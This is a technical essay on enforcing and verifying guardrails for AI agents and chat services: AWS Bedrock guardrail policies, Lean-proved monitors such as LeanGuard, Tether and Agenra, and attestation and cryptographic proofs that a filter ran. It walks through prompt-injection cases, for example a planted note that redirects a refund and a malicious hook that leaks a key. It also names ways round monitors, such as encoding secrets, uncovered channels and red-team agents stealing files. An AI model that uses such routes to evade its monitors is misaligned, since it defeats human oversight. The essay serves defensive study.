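A company that rents a model can't change how the provider's computers are set up, but it can restrict who may call the model and how. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that makes permission to call a model depend on using a specified guardrail. The condition applies to all Invoke and Converse calls, the ordinary ways for a program to send a prompt to a model on Amazon's Bedrock platform. AWS rejects any request that names a different guardrail.

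In plain notation, an administrator could write:

```
DENY    every Invoke or Converse call
TO      any model
UNLESS  the request names guardrail G, version 3
```

AWS refuses a request that names version 2, another guardrail or no guardrail. If the request names version 3, whether it may proceed depends on the company's other rules. It matters that the rule is written as a denial, because in AWS a denial overrides any permission. If the administrator instead wrote "allow calls that name G", a broader permission elsewhere could still allow calls that don't name G.

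A solver can check such a rule for every possible request. Let g(r) be the guardrail that request r names. A bypass is a request for which

allowed(r) ∧ ¬denied(r) ∧ g(r) ≠ G3

where G3 is version 3 of guardrail G. For Invoke and Converse calls, the rule denies r whenever g(r) ≠ G3. The formula then requires r to be both denied and not denied, so no request satisfies it, whatever the company's other permissions are. Iammongkol and colleagues cite earlier work by Hughes and Bultan, who translated access policies into logical formulas of this kind and had a solver compare them.

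The rule above doesn't cover InvokeAgent, the call that starts an agent, so if another rule permits that call, the solver will report it as a bypass. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated check that looks for the guardrail condition on InvokeAgent as well. But AWS announced the condition only for Invoke and Converse calls, so adding InvokeAgent to the rule may not work. It is safer to deny agent calls altogether until a test shows that the guardrail applies. The rule also doesn't cover models hosted outside Bedrock. AWS offers a separate call, ApplyGuardrail, for checking their text, but the customer's own program has to make that call.

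Datadog's check is weaker than a proof because it confirms only that a guardrail condition is present. It may not detect that the condition specifies a lax guardrail or that a second policy grants wider access.

According to Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, a newer mechanism, Bedrock policies, can apply a guardrail automatically across all of a company's accounts. A developer who forgets the guardrail then gets a filtered reply instead of an error. Each guardrail still belongs to one region, so the administrator has to set one up in every region where the company uses models and block any region without one. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a managed AWS gateway for agents that can run guardrail checks inside its allow-or-deny rules. Like ARM, the gateway can check only the calls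 that developers route through it.

Even a perfect rule controls only which guardrail a request names, so a request that names a guardrail in detect or asynchronous mode still satisfies the rule. The trusted computing base includes AWS's rule engine and everyone with permission to edit the rule.

### Many routes to the same effect

One objection to checkpoints is that an agent has many ways to do the same thing. If a rule blocks the email tool, the agent can open a webmail site in its browser or run a command that sends the message. A list of forbidden tools will always be incomplete. *Kairos* notes that FORGE, a monitor that works on declared tool calls, does not control direct network connections or the effects of shell commands.

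Files make the problem harder because their effects can come later. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent follows a malicious guide and adds a hook to a repository, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. The script does no harm until it runs, when it sends the developer's private key to the attacker. If the monitor approved the file and the developer then saved a version on an unprotected computer, the key would leave by a route that the monitor doesn't control. Kairos instead holds the file in its private copy and lets the agent continue. The hook runs inside the microVM, the monitor blocks it from sending the key, and the second model discards the hook.

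Shared storage can also let text bypass the filter in a chat service. Suppose the model server writes its drafts to a log for debugging, and a support website displays the log. Anyone who can open the website can then read text that the filter blocked, even if the diagram shows the log as an internal component. A cache shared with another product can expose blocked text in the same way.

The best approach is to block all outbound traffic by default and permit only listed channels, so that any channel engineers leave off the list stays closed. The list should include every effect outside the compartment: text to users, tool calls, writes to shared storage, log entries, and the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address, since an agent can hide data in the name. Engineers then put a gate on each listed channel.

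Such a list can be complete because its entries are channels rather than tools. Email, webmail and a shell command all become network requests at the boundary, so one gate covers them. That gate may still misjudge a request, which is a failure of accuracy. Kairos detects sensitive data by matching it against what the agent has read, so an agent can evade detection by encoding a secret before sending it.

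Default denial makes agents with open-ended work fail many more tasks. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, Kairos's written policy approved 83% of actions by itself and left the rest to a second model. When its developers made the monitor refuse those remaining actions instead, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 85.1%, because one refused action can make a whole task fail. Attack success barely changed, so the second model mostly recovered lost work rather than adding security. Default denial also requires upkeep. In the system Iammongkol and colleagues built, adding an address means running the proof tools again, and an address with two spellings needs two entries.

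A chat service that sends text and uses a few tools can probably work with a short list of channels. A coding agent that installs software from many sites will need a longer list, and each added channel gives its filter more to check.

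## What do machine-checked guardrails for AI agents prove?

A gate on every channel also needs correct rules for what to let through. A few comparisons may be enough for a chat reply, but for an agent that refunds orders or runs commands, the decision can depend on who owns the order, what the customer has confirmed and what the agent did earlier. A bug in that logic could let a forbidden action through. Three research systems from 2026 use proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to rule out many such bugs. The proofs cover how the gate handles actions that reach it, and all three systems rely on the assumption that every relevant action does.

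### One definition for the check and the theorem

A proof about a separate model of a program, such as a state machine, can go out of date. Lean avoids this problem for code written in Lean, because a Lean function is both a program that a computer can run and a mathematical object that a theorem can describe. In simplified form, part of an output gate might look like this:

```
def mayRelease (record : Verdict) (text : String) (user : User) : Bool :=
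  record.result == allow &&
  record.hash   == hash text &&
  record.user   == user

theorem release_needs_allow :
  mayRelease record text user = true → record.result = allow
```

The server runs `mayRelease` on each reply, and the theorem holds for that same function on every possible record, text and user. If a programmer replaces the first "and" (`&&`) with "or", the function accepts a blocked reply whenever the hash and the user match. The theorem is then false, so Lean rejects its proof and the build fails.

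The user doesn't appear in this theorem's statement, so a programmer could delete the last line of the function and the proof would still succeed. The theorem also doesn't prove that the record came from the real classifier, or that the server calls `mayRelease` before every send.

### Rules for a customer-service agent

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts a Lean program between an agent and its tools. In the main example, a shop's agent handling an exchange reads a note that an attacker planted in a tool's output. Following the note, the agent tries to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms, and the corrected call goes through.

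A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorised class, and LeanGuard refuses any action without one. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer having confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks an action whatever the other rules allow. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no forbid holds ∧ every relevant rule evaluates without error

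The last condition makes the system fail closed when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the order's status is not "shipped", and the database returns no status. A carelessly written program would allow the cancellation, because a blank isn't "shipped". LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the cancellation.

Rules can also refer to earlier events through past-time operators like those in the trace rule. For example, a rule can require the agent to read an order's status before changing the order. Such rules are easy to get wrong in code, so Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language a second time, using a separate Lean library for temporal logic. They proved that the running program and this independent definition agree on every possible history. If LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy as the temporal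 logic defines it. Lean checks the proofs when engineers build the policy, so they add no delay for customers. Because Lean lets programmers fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, a script rejects any published theorem that relies on one.

To conclude that the agent can't break the policy, Sankar and colleagues must assume that the facts LeanGuard receives match the real database and that every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. The policy can also be wrong. A language model drafted the 45 rules for one set of tests and people corrected them, but no proof can reveal a missing rule.

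LeanGuard's proof covers whether an unused confirmation exists for the exact call, but not how a conversation becomes a confirmation. In the tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded the wrong thing, such as an approval that omitted the customer's payment limit. LeanGuard could then follow its rules correctly and still allow a payment the customer hadn't agreed to.

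### Guaranteed results and measured ones

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks each. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no tool calls that the Lean policy forbids. Without it, they carried out at least 33, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

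The count of zero violations follows from the design, since LeanGuard passes on only the calls it has allowed and the researchers counted violations with the same rules. The result confirms that the researchers connected the monitor correctly in a test environment where the agent could reach the tools only through it. The effect on ordinary work is more informative. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard reported which rule the agent had broken, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent learned only that its call had failed, success fell to 68.9%.

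A language model judge also checked runs for breaches of the benchmark's original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and its explanations, even though LeanGuard had allowed every call in those runs. The judge was sometimes wrong because it lacked facts that LeanGuard had checked. In other cases, the agent had broken a requirement that nobody had translated into Lean, such as the rule against transferring a customer to a human too early.

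The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against malicious instructions. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had allowed the agent to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. Harmless travel and finance tasks that had usually succeeded now always failed, because they required a booking or a trade. LeanGuard also blocked patient registration in the medical tests.

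Much of the protection on DTap therefore came from switching off writes, which an administrator could do without a formal proof. The telecom tasks are better evidence, because the harmless ones rarely needed to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. These rates leave out runs that the benchmark couldn't score, about 10% without LeanGuard and 14% with it. A company that wants its agent to make bookings must grant some write permissions, and DTap doesn't show how well LeanGuard would then perform.

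When LeanGuard refuses a call because of a wrong argument, Lean can search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it. This is possible because the policies are written in Lean, and it would be hard to do with an ordinary rule engine. Sankar and colleagues found such a repair for 88 of 252 recorded refusals of this kind, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The proof covers only the policy, and whether the new call is what the customer wants depends on a separate definition of acceptable edits. LeanGuard doesn't yet use these repairs while an agent is running.

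### Commands with hidden effects

A shell command is harder to judge than a refund because its text may not reveal what it will do. A command that runs a script, for example, could read any file and send it anywhere. LeanGuard refuses general shell commands because it can't determine their effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each command in a disposable sandbox and observes its effects before making them permanent.

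Like Kairos, Tether keeps file changes in a temporary copy and uses a proxy to hold network requests until a monitor decides whether to allow them. Tether adds a tracer that records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files or send data. It translates the tracer's and the proxy's records into abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that site", and the monitor, which is written in Lean, checks them against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether saves the changes to the real files; otherwise it discards them. The proxy forwards a held request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far.

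In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company wants to keep its server inventory private but lets an agent upload status reports to GitHub. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and the report with the label Public. The policy allows uploads of Public files only. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Action that Tether infers | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
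| 1. Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | deny | Sensitive |

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, so a monitor that judges each command by its text alone must treat them the same way. Tether can distinguish them because the Sensitive label moved with the data. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label carries over each time. The agent can still upload a different report made from a public template.

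Labels can also spread too far. System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the written text came from the first file, so Tether treats the text as if it did. For example, if an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens secret files. Tether then treats the agent as having read them and blocks some of its later actions.

### What "non-bypassable" means in Tether

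A Tether policy can require another policy, so a product team could write its own rules and also require the security team's. Sistla and colleagues proved that if the required policy denies an action, the combined policy denies it too, whatever exceptions or defaults the product team adds. They call this "non-bypassability of requirements". This guarantee is useful because on some cloud platforms a request can replace a strict guardrail with a looser one.

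The name of Tether's theorem could easily mislead, because in Anderson's reference monitor, a check that nobody can bypass is one that always runs. The theorem covers only how policies combine once the monitor has an action to evaluate. It remains true even if a command changes a file by a route that the tracer can't detect, in which case the monitor never evaluates the change.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can bring data labelled Secret into its working memory. They used a language model to write such proofs, which is reasonable because Lean checks the result. But these theorems also start from abstract actions, so the translation from system calls to abstract actions is part of the trusted computing base, along with the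 operating system's kernel, the tracer and the network proxy.

The researchers tested this translation rather than proving it correct. One program generated plans for moving data between files and calculated the right decision for each. It then carried out the plans using randomly chosen methods, such as ordinary copying, chains of programs or direct transfers inside the kernel, and compared Tether's decisions with the expected ones. In a separate test, the researchers told an AI agent to steal secret files or alter protected ones without being stopped. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attacks against the first version of Tether and in none after two rounds of repairs. One of the gaps in the first version involved hard links, which give one file several names.

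The theorem about required policies doesn't depend on the tracer, so it held even while those attacks were succeeding. The improvement came from testing and repairing unproved code. The test covered only ten tasks, so the final 0% can't rule out further gaps.

### Which attacks the 100% figure covers

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. Both contain trajectories, which are recordings of agents doing ordinary work, with or without sabotage. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks, 199 from the first benchmark and 145 from the second. It wrongly stopped 5 of 218 harmless trajectories (2.3%) on the first and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) on the second. The language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, given the same policy, caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless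 trajectories.

A trajectory was in scope only if all its actions ran in the foreground, the tracer could capture them and Tether had a model of their effects. The researchers excluded trajectories that they couldn't replay, for example because an outside service was unavailable. Of the rest, they classed 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena as requiring someone to understand the content. For instance, an agent that adds a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data can go. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model. A stricter policy can block these activities or ask the user about them, but Sistla and colleagues don't report its false-positive rate. The rate could be high, because many ordinary programming tasks use a database.

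The 100% recall therefore applies to attacks whose effects Tether can observe and model. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark trajectories, so it may do worse on new tasks. Even if the 344 attacks were a random sample of future in-scope attacks, the 3/n rule would only put the miss rate below about 0.9%.

False positives may matter more in daily use. Tether's overall false-positive rate is 4.7%. If one agent run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack. Users who see that many false alarms may start to approve everything.

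### Trusted sanitizers and reviewers

*Agenra*, the authorisation system whose monitor checks approvals without assessing the reviewer, also separates proved parts from trusted ones. In its main example, an agent must extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and email her the result once. A hostile document might contain instructions to send the whole report, use another address or send the email again. Agenra's Lean core checks that the text is labelled Public, that it came from a designated sanitizer, that the recipient matches the address in the directory and that the agent hasn't already sent the email.

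Lean proofs cover important parts of the running code, including the functions that match and count permissions, trace where an argument came from, and check the history of earlier calls. The sanitizer is ordinary application code and has no such proof. The monitor labels its output Public because the application's developers declared it to be, so every check will still pass if the sanitizer leaves a column of salaries in the report.

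The sanitizer can also receive the wrong input. Under the policy in *Agenra*'s experiments, an agent can run an attacker's text through the sanitizer and send the result to Alice, because the rule checks which tool produced the text but not what went into that tool. Adding one rule prevents this. The proofs couldn't have revealed the flaw, because the monitor was correctly enforcing its policy.

For a sensitive call such as sending an email, a human reviewer can approve one exact message. The approval identifies the operation, the stored text and the recipient. If the agent edits the text, the approval no longer matches. Agenra marks the approval as used before the mail program runs, so it can't be reused even if sending fails. This approval works much like the single-use pass for an output filter. The guarantee assumes complete mediation, meaning that every sensitive call goes through Agenra's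 check.

A Python program surrounds the Lean core. It translates the policy, passes each proposed call to Lean and then runs the tool. It must run exactly the call that Lean checked. *Agenra* lists this program among its trusted parts and says that its boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. If the agent could run its own Python in the same process, it might reach the mail program directly, without Lean checking the call.

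Agenra's most original proofs concern changes to a policy. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the monitor uses the first one that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, although the original policy allowed both deletions in that order. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the original policy did not allow.

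Agenra can prove that some changes to a policy preserve every sequence of calls the old policy allowed. Of 51 changes written for the study, it certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. This check can't show that a change is safe, because the new policy may also allow unsafe sequences that the old one blocked. For example, raising a limit on emails from one to two preserves every sequence allowed before, but also allows a second email.

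### How much of a real policy can a program check?

These systems can enforce only rules that someone can write as a program. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents and found that 85% had no requirements precise enough to verify. Most contained no written requirements, and others had only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

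They then analysed the policies for three narrower agents: the customer-service agents of τ²-bench, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. After removing statements that weren't requirements on the agent, they judged that ordinary program logic could enforce 93 of the 126 remaining requirements (74%). That included 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for medical records. Language models wrote the medical policy because that benchmark didn't have one, so its lower share is weaker evidence about what a hospital would ask for. Without the medical policy, the total is 59 of 69 (86%).

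Most of these checks are simple. For example, a program can confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information, and all five were in the medical policy. By contrast, about a quarter of the calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench broke a rule about earlier events. The two findings may be compatible, because engineers can often turn a rule about earlier events into a check on stored data. For example, "Modify an order only once" becomes a simple check if the database records each modification.

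The requirements that Hong and colleagues couldn't enforce were of four kinds: keeping a certain tone, such as remaining neutral; not making up information; following a conversational procedure; and using common sense, such as recognising whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation. Engineers could replace that last requirement with a rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule, but it would refuse a customer who asks for "some money back".

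A better model reduces violations without eliminating them. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on τ²-bench, the share of runs that broke a requirement fell from 52% to 20%. Accepting either rate makes little sense for a rule that a program can check exactly.

### A verified decision and verified coverage

Let D be the function that decides whether to allow an action, and let c be the action together with the facts and history that D receives. The developers of such systems prove a claim about decisions:

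for every c, if D(c) = allow, then c satisfies the policy

Coverage is a claim about the whole system:

every action that takes effect was first checked by D, which returned "allow"

A program that never calls D satisfies the first claim but violates the second. Both claims are needed to conclude that every action satisfies the policy, as is the assumption that c describes the real action and state of the world.

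Suppose a shop installs LeanGuard but overlooks an old support tool that has its own password for the refund database. If the agent can use that tool, it can issue refunds that LeanGuard never checks. LeanGuard's theorem remains true, and its log contains no forbidden refunds. To verify coverage, engineers could put the agent in a compartment that connects only to the monitor, or analyse the surrounding code for routes that bypass it.

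Tether comes closest to including this work, because it observes commands where they reach the operating system instead of relying on a list of tools. But it also has to block some interfaces, such as shared memory, that let programs move data without making the system calls it traces. A company that buys a "formally verified guardrail" should therefore ask for the exact statement of the theorem and for separate evidence that no action can take effect without the check.

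### From tool calls to text

LeanGuard checks an agent's tool calls but not its replies to the user, so attacks that need only text can still succeed. On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, and Sankar and colleagues found that it hadn't allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. For text-only attacks in customer service and travel, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

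Engineers could close this route by treating each reply as a tool call that sends text to a user. In LeanGuard's terms, the policy might be:

```
PERMIT    a reply to the current user
REQUIRE   the classifier returned "allow" for this exact text,
          this user and the current policy version
FORBID    a reply that the classifier has blocked under this version
```

If the classifier returns no verdict, the requirement fails and the system doesn't release the reply. The existing kind of proof would carry over to ordering (the verdict comes before the release) and binding (the verdict belongs to this text and this user). For these purposes, a classifier's verdict is much like a customer's confirmation, because both are records that must exist, match and still be valid.

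The proof would not cover the meaning of the text, because LeanGuard can't look up whether a paragraph is harmful the way it looks up who owns an order. A classifier would have to supply that judgment, and the proof would rely on its answer without verifying it. Sistla and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for attacks that depend on content, in which a trusted classifier runs alongside Tether and the guarantee holds only as far as the classifier is correct.

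For predictable messages, engineers can use templates instead of relying on a classifier. Hong and colleagues include response templates among their guardrails, so that after a cancellation the customer sees a fixed summary instead of text written by the model. A template that takes the bill amount directly from the database would also prevent an agent from misreporting it, provided the agent couldn't add its own text. A homework helper has to answer unexpected questions, so most of its replies can't come from templates, and somebody still has to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

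## How can an outsider confirm that the declared filter ran?

Proofs, program analysis and log matching all require access to the service's code, servers or records. A user sees only the reply, and a regulator may see little more than the documents the company provides. Because a filter passes approved text on unaltered, an approved reply looks the same as one that was never checked. The operator also has a reason to skip the check, because it uses computing time and delays every reply.

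According to *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a system for proving what a language model computed, only contracts currently deter a provider from swapping in a cheaper model or returning forged results. Similarly, users have little more than a contract to assure them that a promised filter runs. They can send test requests, but an operator that recognises the testers can filter only their requests. Comparing replies statistically doesn't help much either. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites earlier work in which such tests failed to detect a substituted model when the provider used it for 20% of requests or fewer.

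A signed receipt with each reply, stating that version 3 of the filter allowed the text, isn't enough to confirm that the filter ran. As Song points out, the receipt is a statement by the operator, the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. It makes a lie easier to punish if somebody discovers it, but it doesn't help anyone discover it. Outsiders need evidence that the operator can't simply make up, which can come from hardware that reports which program it is running, from a cryptographic proof about the filter's calculation, or from repeating that calculation.

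### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs inside it. Attestation is a statement identifying the code loaded there, signed by the hardware or the cloud company. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to show users that a guardrail had checked an agent's response.

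In their setting, a developer runs an agent as an online service, keeps its design secret and claims to use a public guardrail. The guardrail is part of a wrapper, a program that handles everything entering or leaving the agent, including tool calls. The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer publishes the wrapper, with the guardrail and its settings. Anyone can calculate the wrapper's hash.
2. The protected environment loads the wrapper and records its hash, called the measurement *m*.
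3. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its design stays secret.
4. A user sends an input *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r*.
5. The wrapper calculates a commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the platform to sign a document containing *m* and *d*.
6. The user checks the signature against the platform's public key, compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, and recalculates *d* from the conversation.

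The signature prevents the developer from forging the document. Editing the guardrail changes *m*, and if the developer attaches the document to a different response, *d* no longer matches.

All this shows only that the published wrapper produced this response. To show that every response is filtered, somebody must also analyse the wrapper's code and confirm that it sends each response through the guardrail before committing to it. Attestation makes that analysis useful to outsiders because it lets them check that the analysed code is the code running on a machine they can't inspect.

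Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram, and ran it in AWS's Nitro Enclaves. To simulate cheating, they changed a line of the guardrail 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the user's check caught every attempt. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers connected the parts correctly. They did not test whether text could get around the guardrail inside an intact wrapper.

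The protected environment made each step take 25% to 38% longer. Writing a reply to a prompt from a toxicity dataset took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and the safety check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, which few people would notice in a chat. The whole protected system has to fit in memory, so it needed a larger server. That server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. The ratio would be much smaller for a company that already rents large servers.

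### Gaps that a valid attestation leaves

The wrapper has to confine an agent that the measurement doesn't cover. An agent that can run commands inside the protected environment may be able to send text without calling the guardrail, or to request a signature on arbitrary text. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part of the agent to prompts and other material that can't run as a program. This suits a developer who only needs to keep a system prompt secret, but one with secret code would have to publish it or find another way to confine it.

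The wrapper was also large, with a Linux kernel, Python, Node.js and other libraries all in the trusted computing base. A matching hash shows that this is the published bundle, but the bundle may still contain bugs.

In the safety tests, the wrapper sent each text through the API of a company called OpenRouter to Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier running elsewhere. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from OpenRouter and contained code to act on it, but not which model produced the verdict. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached OpenRouter's genuine server, but the only evidence of which classifier ran is OpenRouter's own claim, and Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to accept it. Running the classifier in protected hardware would solve this problem, and speed is probably not the obstacle. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 processor in which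 protection reduced throughput by 15.4% for single requests and 2.9% for 64 at once.

Users must also trust AWS to measure the code correctly and guard the signing keys. This involves no new company, since the developer already depends on AWS to host the agent, but users who never chose AWS still have to trust it.

Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can test misleading replies against it in private until some pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows valid proofs while deceiving its readers. They warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They also found that the guardrail made many mistakes even when nobody was attacking it.

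Another weakness of the Telegram version is that its signed document covers the reply but not the question. If the agent answers "Yes, that dose is safe" to a question about one tablet, the developer could show the same attested reply to somebody who asked about ten. Including the question in the commitment, as in step 5, prevents this. The developer could still send an old reply to a new user who asks an identical question, perhaps after withdrawing that version of the guardrail. In Song's system, the user's software adds a fresh random number to each request, so no earlier proof can match it.

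### Replies that arrive without a proof

Each attestation covers a single response. In the Telegram demonstration, the agent supplies an attestation when a user asks for it or when the question seems important. A dishonest operator could answer most messages from a second copy of the agent that has no guardrail and switch to the protected copy whenever somebody asks for proof, so every proof that anyone checked would be valid.

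The same would be true of an honest operator that forgot a route. If Anthropic had attested its bioweapon classifiers on its public products, those attestations would have been genuine, but the 133 million contractor exchanges would have had none.

Recipients must reject any output that lacks a proof; otherwise, proofs of individual responses can't show that every output was filtered. The recipient's software can enforce this by displaying a reply only when the signature, measurement and commitment are all correct. This check took about 5 milliseconds in Jin and colleagues' tests, so it adds almost no delay. But an operator that supplies its own chat app could leave the check out, and few users would know. The check gives stronger assurance in software that somebody else controls, such as a messaging platform or an employer's network gateway.

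This arrangement suits tool calls better than chat, because the recipient of a tool call is often another company's program. A bank could refuse an agent's payment request unless the request includes a valid attestation for the exact amount and payee, and the agent's operator couldn't turn off this verification. The bank would also have to reject any attestation it had already accepted.

Proofs take longer when a reply is streamed. Attesting to 256 fragments at 98 milliseconds each would take 25 seconds. Jin and colleagues turned streaming off, although they consider their design compatible with it. The protected environment could instead create its own signing key, obtain one attestation for that key, and sign each fragment with it, which is much faster than attesting to each fragment.

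An auditor can't count on every recipient to refuse text without proof that it was filtered, so the auditor would have to compare all outgoing traffic with the attestations. This is log matching with entries the operator can't forge. Traffic on any route the auditor doesn't know about would still go unchecked.

### When the operator owns the machine

Attestation is also reliable only if nobody can extract the hardware's signing keys. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can extract them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors that uses a monitoring device attached to the computer's memory. Hobbyists could build the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The researchers recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully trusted and up to date.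 Anyone who holds such a key can sign false statements about what any machine is running. The researchers used this ability to run AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges the work but maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, as Intel had already said of two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. A software update apparently can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

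The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's staff and worries about remote intruders. It fits output filters less well, because the machine's owner may be the one trying to skip the filter. A small developer who rents a server from AWS can't open the case, so attestation still constrains that developer. (Chuang and colleagues don't describe an attack on AWS's Nitro system.) But an AI company with its own data centres has physical access to its servers, so its attestation is good evidence against misconfiguration and remote tampering, and considerably weaker evidence that the company didn't deliberately skip its filter.

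Some blockchain projects that relied on protected hardware have responded by requiring evidence that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or by accepting only listed processors. An auditor could demand the same of an AI company, preferably with hardware in a building the company doesn't control.

### Proving the calculation itself

A cryptographic proof can remove the hardware from the trusted computing base. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains the two main ingredients. A commitment hides a value and prevents the sender from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

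For an output filter, the provider would publish a commitment to the filter's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With each reply, it would send a proof that the committed filter returns "allow" for that text. An honest provider can always produce this proof, and the chance that a dishonest one could prove something false is negligible. The filter can stay secret, which isn't possible in Proof-of-Guardrail.

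Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and a checker can test a multiplication without repeating it. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a method that folds each matrix with a random number *z*. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying X by W gives Y:

```
X = | 1  2 |     W = | 5  6 |     Y = | 19  22 |
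    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

With *z* = 10, the four entries of Y fold into one number:

19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539

The checker folds the columns of X and the rows of W, multiplies each pair and adds the results:

(1 + 3 × 100) × (5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100) × (7 + 8 × 10) = 19,565 + 34,974 = 54,539

The totals agree. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the first total would have been 55,539. In this example, a false Y can match by chance for at most three values of *z*, and real systems draw *z* from such a large range that a chance match is very unlikely. The provider must commit to the matrices before learning *z*, since otherwise it could construct a false answer that matches. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications, while folding takes about two million.

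Hiding the weights and handling the other steps of the network take far more computation. Proof systems work with whole numbers, but neural networks use fractions and functions such as exponentials. When Wang converted DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to whole numbers, it grew from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. On one workstation, proving just the step that turns words into numbers took 4,823 seconds. Proving one step that encodes word positions took 19,275 seconds, more than five hours, and the model repeats such a step in every layer.

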